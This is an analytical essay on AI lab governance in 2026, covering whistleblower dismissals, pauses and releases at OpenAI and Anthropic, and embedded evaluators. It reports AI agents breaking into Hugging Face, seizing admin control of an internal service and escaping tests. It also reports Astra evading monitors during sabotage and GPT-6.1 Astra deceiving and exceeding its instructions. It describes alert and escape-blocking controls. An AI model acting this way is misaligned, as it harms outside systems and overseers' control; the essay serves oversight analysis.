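Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September with a public warning about where AI was heading. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in by a competitor's agents contributed to his decision. He complained that excessive fear of rivals sometimes affected people's reasoning at Anthropic. This is a much milder criticism than accusing the company of hiding a dangerous test result or punishing someone for reporting one.

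Coxon had already given up his unvested shares, and Anthropic could no longer dismiss him. He also did not need confidential documents to argue that the whole industry was moving too fast. A researcher who wants to expose a flaw in a specific model would usually have to disclose confidential details, so Coxon's experience is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat that person.

Several of his former colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns and kept their jobs. They took more risk than he did, because they still worked at Anthropic and, in most cases, probably had shares to lose. But Dario Amodei had signed the July letter, so employees who said that AI was moving dangerously fast were not far from the company's own position. Better evidence of Anthropic's tolerance of dissent would be an employee who publicly opposed a release that Amodei wanted and kept both their job and their manager's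 good opinion.

Coxon's resignation attracted attention from lawmakers and others outside the field. Four days later, in September, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The resignation may not have prompted the promise, since Altman had other reasons to make it. METR had published its report on the break-in in late August, and OpenAI had faced criticism for giving its investigators only six days inside.

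### Who spoke, and what happened to them

OpenAI had lost two other critics earlier in 2026. The American radio station KFGO reported that a researcher had resigned over OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users, and had explained why in a New York Times essay. KFGO also reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

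| Who spoke | Concern | Whom they told | Employed at the time? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security | The company, then its board | Yes | OpenAI fired him, citing a leak |
| Safety executive, OpenAI, 2026 | AI erotica | People at the company | Yes | OpenAI fired her, citing discrimination |
| Researcher, OpenAI, 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | The public | Resigned | Press coverage |
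| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Monitoring of models and outside scrutiny | Colleagues; Korbak and Balesni also worked with outsiders | Yes | OpenAI fired them, citing mishandled information |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | The direction of AI | The public | Resigned | Attention from lawmakers |
| Coxon's former colleagues, Anthropic, 2026 | The same | The public | Yes | They kept their jobs |

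Everyone in the table whom OpenAI dismissed had raised a concern while working there. In each case the company attributed the dismissal to something else, and the person disputed that explanation. This pattern would arise if OpenAI invented pretexts to remove critics, but also if it fired people for misconduct regardless of their opinions, because reporters are much more likely to write about a dismissed safety researcher than a dismissed accountant.

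If OpenAI fired 40 people a year for breaking rules and one employee in 20 were known for raising safety concerns, it would fire about two such people a year even if it treated everyone identically. Nobody outside the company knows the real figures. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, but a list of fired critics would not be enough to show whether the company treats critics differently. A fair test would also have to identify employees who broke similar rules and kept their jobs, and compare the share of critics in the two groups.

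The people who kept their jobs had spoken publicly about a general danger, while most of those OpenAI fired had been in disputes about particular products or internal practices. A specific warning is more useful to a board, but it threatens someone's project and is more likely to involve secrets. People who give specific warnings may therefore face more retaliation and break more rules. The table doesn't show how much either explains the firings, and it lists too few people from Anthropic to compare the two companies.

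### Evidence for a chilling effect

Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "you could be next, without being told why". Former employees had already made similar claims. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, described a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He also complained that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

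Kokotajlo and the three knew OpenAI well and still had friends there, so their claims deserve some weight. But they had all left in conflict with the company, and none can know what hundreds of former colleagues are choosing not to say. Some OpenAI staff kept speaking after the 2024 dismissals. Two warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in, and 394 signed the July 2026 letter. A chilling effect could still have made fewer people willing to speak, or steered them towards safer subjects.

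OpenAI could also want its staff to be more cautious about sending model designs to outsiders. If the dismissals have that effect, the company's rules are working as intended. A chilling effect is harmful when employees also stop reporting dangers through channels that the company permits. Leaks and internal safety reports should therefore be counted separately. If leaks fell after 1 October while safety reports held steady, that would support OpenAI's account, whereas a fall in both would support the researchers' warning.

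Counting reports alone would be misleading, because OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models that autumn. Fewer tests should mean fewer problems to report, even if nobody is afraid to report them. An auditor would need an independent count of those problems. OpenAI's automatic monitors could supply part of that count, since they flag suspicious behaviour whether or not an employee mentions it.

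Suppose the monitors found 50 serious incidents in the three months before the dismissals, and staff independently reported 20 of them, or 40%. In the next three months the monitors found 30, and staff reported 6, or 20%. If staff had still reported 40%, there would have been 12 reports, so 8 of the 14 fewer reports are due to the drop in incidents and the other 6 to the lower rate of reporting. The auditor could then check whether reporting had also fallen at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where staff had read the same news but had a different employer. A similar fall there could mean that something else had changed, such as people relying more on monitors, or that fear of dismissal had spread to other labs.

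An anonymous survey could reach people who never filed a report. It should ask whether they had a specific safety concern in the past three months that they did not raise, and why, since people are poor at predicting whether they would report a hypothetical danger. Boeing's 2016 survey found fear of raising concerns two years before the first crash. Staff would have to trust whoever ran the survey to hide their identities, and the results would need to be compared with answers from before October. Without those earlier answers, a high level of fear might have existed long before the dismissals.

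Any effect of the dismissals may appear sooner in the work OpenAI's safety staff do with outside groups. If staff publish fewer papers with outside researchers, or if METR's questions start going through lawyers, the dismissals may have changed behaviour even among people who would still report a dangerous model to their manager. Papers take months to write, so a drop in their number would show up late, but METR would notice unanswered messages within days.

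None of these measures would catch everyone. A researcher who starts a message to METR but deletes it after remembering what happened to Korbak leaves nothing for a reporter or an auditor to find. The same is true of a researcher whose manager fixes the problem and thanks her.

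## Decisions to stop, delay or go ahead

A warning protects people only if someone with the power to stop the work acts on it. The table compares eleven decisions, ten by AI labs and one by OpenAI's partner Microsoft. The first six were to go ahead and the last five were to hold back. Where only a company's name appears under "Who decided", the company presented the decision as its own.

| Decision | Who raised the risk | Who decided | Who could have overruled them | What happened |
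|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ChatGPT, November 2022 | No one publicly | OpenAI's executives | The board, which Helen Toner says did not know | The launch went ahead |
| Test GPT-4 in India, late 2022 | No one publicly | Microsoft | A joint safety board, which had not reviewed the test | The test went ahead |
| Release a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
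| Keep testing new models quickly, months before July 2026 | Two employees | OpenAI's executives | The board or its safety committee, if anyone told them | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Let a test run continue, 27 June 2026 | A monitoring tool | On-call staff | Their managers | Agents kept control of an internal service until it crashed |
| Release GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI released it but restricted some features |
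| Delay an open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI | Sam Altman | OpenAI's board | OpenAI released it in August 2025 |
| Withhold Claude Mythos from general release, April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's board | A safer version followed in June |
| Pause some training at OpenAI, summer 2026 | The break-in and tests of Astra | OpenAI's executives | OpenAI's board | A two-week pause, with the largest run on hold for longer |
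| Pause some training at Anthropic, summer 2026 | Two incidents during testing | Anthropic | Anthropic's board | A pause of several weeks |
| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI did not release it |

### Three early decisions to go ahead

Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT launched, said on a podcast in 2024, after leaving the board, that the directors had no advance notice and learned about the launch on Twitter. Altman disagreed with her recollection. He said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, that the model behind it had been available for months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. Both accounts could be largely right, since executives who expected a minor launch had little reason to announce it to the directors. In that case, the executives would have been deciding which releases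 were important enough to tell the board about.

At around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Microsoft ran the test, and the board's power depended on Microsoft asking for permission, so loyalty to OpenAI's leaders explains little here.

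In the third case the warning did reach the people making the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. Some expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and wrote that launching had been "the wrong call".

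There is no sign that anyone punished these testers or that they held back their concerns. They lost the argument because they had only an impression, while the case for release rested on numbers. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, so good results could not show that the testers were wrong. OpenAI later promised to block launches based on such impressions, even if it could not measure the problem precisely.

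### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to the article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

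The reporters saw emails from the exchange, which makes it better documented than most disputes inside the labs. The emails show that executives knew of the concern and gave the release schedule as a reason for going ahead, but not what else the executives knew or how specific the warning was. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees. Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, concluded that the company's management should be replaced, which is more than the emails establish.

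The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training described several fast tests running at once. They said the tests produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up, and that the system the tests ran on had no monitoring by default. OpenAI also acknowledged gaps in its monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying that it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools.

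Better monitoring would also have been expensive. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since introduced adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Before July, an executive would have had to accept that cost, and probably a later release, to guard against a problem that had not yet occurred.

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, published on 26 August, a month before the Times article, describes other missed signals. In late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. The staff who investigated traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

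On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal software service they were using as a message board. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, so OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what the agents' messages meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

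Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw. But it would have given OpenAI a reason to ask why agents in separate tests were cooperating. On 5 July, the people with the authority to keep the tests closed lacked information that other staff had held for weeks.

These events can be explained without a loyalty network. The on-call staff may have thought that odd behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability, doubted their authority, or hesitated to interrupt colleagues working to a deadline. As *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out, OpenAI's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

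The emails are more troubling than the on-call decision because the executives had months to follow up a written warning, while the people on call had to judge an unfamiliar event quickly. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Those documents could show whether the warning reached a director.

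### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 28 July, Altman said on a podcast that the attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

A second reason to slow down came from a different model, Astra. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model can reach that level, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

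On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

OpenAI's executives made these decisions, but a rule they had published earlier limited their choices. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. If the executives had carried on as before, they would have broken this rule and might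 also have violated SB 53, which requires the company to follow its framework. Safety staff could have reported that violation with legal protection.

However, OpenAI applies the rule to itself and can change it. Its own staff assessed whether Astra had reached the threshold, and the company was already rewriting the framework, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported. Anthropic had dropped a similar commitment in February 2026. It had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It argued that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if less careful ones kept going.

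On 14 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan reported. Two incidents had prompted the pause, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan does not date the pause, so training may already have been paused when Anthropic made its argument.

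Labs had also held back finished models before that summer. In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, so that OpenAI could do more safety tests, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying that once the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are out, "they can't be pulled back". The delay was described as indefinite but lasted less than a month.

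In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. It released a safer version in June, and Dianne Penn, one of its product leaders, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Both labs sometimes give selected partners a model before other customers, so a lab can still earn money from a model it withholds from the public.

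### Stopping when nobody is sure

OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms from monitoring tools. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Requiring teams to stop work unless they are sure there is no danger could make a large difference, even if the staff are no braver than before. Suppose that, out of 100 alerts, the teams can tell within half an hour that 20 are real and 50 are false, but cannot settle the other 30. They would stop work 20 times if they stopped only when sure of a danger, but 50 times if they continued only when sure there was none. Under the second rule, the person who wants to continue in an uncertain case has to make the argument, instead of the person who is worried.

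Nolan describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own description people still have to carry it out. Some of them belong to the research teams whose work would stop, and OpenAI does not explain in its post who decides if the teams disagree. Anthropic's new tool depends less on people being willing to act, because it blocks what looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment and ends the task before alerting a human. Neither system would have helped the two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives, because they were concerned that there was too little monitoring.

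### Releasing one Astra and cancelling the next

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra respected security limits better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes succeeded.

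The Safety and Security Committee could have delayed this release. Yet OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced Astra's possible risk level on 7 August, the training pause on 18 August or the launch on 3 September. The announcements do not show whether the committee studied the evidence for weeks and approved the release, or whether executives told it what they had already decided. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, has separate sections on the work of the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

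This makes it hard to judge the committee's independence in the case where it mattered most. A one-page statement of when its members received the test results, what they asked for and how they voted would resolve much of the doubt without revealing secrets about the model.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

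This is good evidence that test results can stop a product at a commercially awkward moment. OpenAI had less to lose than it might have, though, because customers had been able to use GPT-6 Astra for 25 days. Withholding the first Astra would have left it with no new flagship model to sell. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so labs may have cancelled other models without the public finding out.

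### Did executives choose to stop?

In all five cases in the table where a company held back, its leaders seem to have chosen to do so. There is no public evidence that a board or committee forced an unwilling executive to stop in any of these cases.

The best counterexample is the two delays that the Safety and Security Committee formally requested, according to Zico Kolter's testimony. He testified before the jury's verdict in May 2026, so he must have been describing releases before Astra. The requests came from outside management, but executives accepted them without resistance.

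Staff below the top ranks also stop work without waiting for a chief executive. OpenAI's incident responders took the compromised service offline on 5 July. The Decoder reports that, the day before the Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI also halted a separate internal deployment that had escaped its test environment. Such stops may be common and rarely reported. A lab also gives up much less by making them than by cancelling a release, and the cybersecurity tests were running again two days after the service went offline.

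Other people can influence executives' decisions to stop. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, employees' bargaining power, which defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, helped slow the company down in 2026.

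Some people in the industry also credited the pauses to the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier". The timing makes this less likely for OpenAI's first pause, since Altman described that pause on the day the letter appeared. The letter may have influenced how long the pauses lasted, or Anthropic's decision to publicise its own pause. But leaders of both companies had signed the letter, so alarm about the break-in could have led to both the letter and the pauses.

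The US government seems to have played a smaller part in the August decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls*. That ability would help only if someone were willing to use it.

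Executives with large shareholdings may have had a selfish reason to pause. Both companies were preparing to go public, and another break-in could have frightened investors. Suppose a two-week pause would reduce a company's value by 0.5%, and continuing has a 5% chance of causing an incident that would reduce it by 20%. The expected loss from continuing is 1%, so a shareholder who cared only about money would pause. If the chance of an incident were 2%, the expected loss would be 0.4% and the same shareholder would continue, however badly the incident might hurt people outside the company.

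Equity therefore gives leaders a reason to avoid disasters that investors would notice, so it doesn't always push them towards a faster release. The more a disaster would cost the company, the stronger that reason is. This may explain why the summer's pauses came after a public break-in, while the two employees' earlier warning about the same weakness changed nothing. Executives may instead have found an actual break-in more convincing than a prediction.

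In several of the other cases, too, the labs tended to stop after an incident or a clear test result, and went ahead when the warning was a person's judgment. These cases leave out warnings that managers quietly heeded, but if the pattern is real, staff will need time and computing power to turn a worry into evidence, as well as protection from dismissal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

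### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators have no unvested shares in the lab and do not depend on its executives for promotion. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to embed some of them on a lasting basis. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covered METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

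The arrangement goes well beyond what METR had that summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over six days in total, according to the copy of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could examine what had already gone wrong, but someone there all year might notice a problem before it causes harm.

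| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who is embedded | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| What they may examine | Much of what employees can see | An agreed scope for each |
| Can the lab block a report? | No, but it can require narrow redactions | No, but it can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No |

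Each lab therefore chooses who checks it. An evaluator that wants to keep working with a lab has a reason to avoid unnecessary quarrels, even if it takes no money. Friendships with lab staff can help an evaluator learn what is really happening, but after the October dismissals OpenAI's staff may be more careful about what they say.

Some evaluators criticise labs they have worked with. Greenblatt publicly criticised Astra within weeks of investigating OpenAI's agents at the company's invitation. Evaluators have also published gaps in the monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI's use of four organisations offers some protection too, because one that understates a problem risks embarrassment if another reports it. At Anthropic, evaluators other than METR have less access and weaker rights to publish.

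Redactions are less worrying if the evaluator can disclose how much they matter. In the August report, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can't check that statement, but METR would be risking its reputation if it were false. A lab that wanted to hide an embarrassing finding would also have to persuade METR not to disclose the omission.

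Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work for a regulator inside the bank it oversees. The comparison fits their access better than their power. A bank regulator can order changes, and a bank that dislikes the findings cannot switch regulators. METR can only report what it finds and rely on executives, directors, officials or the public to act.

Evaluators' influence therefore comes mainly from publishing their findings, so delays in publication matter. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might have reached the Critical level and two days after confirming that it had. A report held back for a month could have come too late for the committee to use it to delay the launch.
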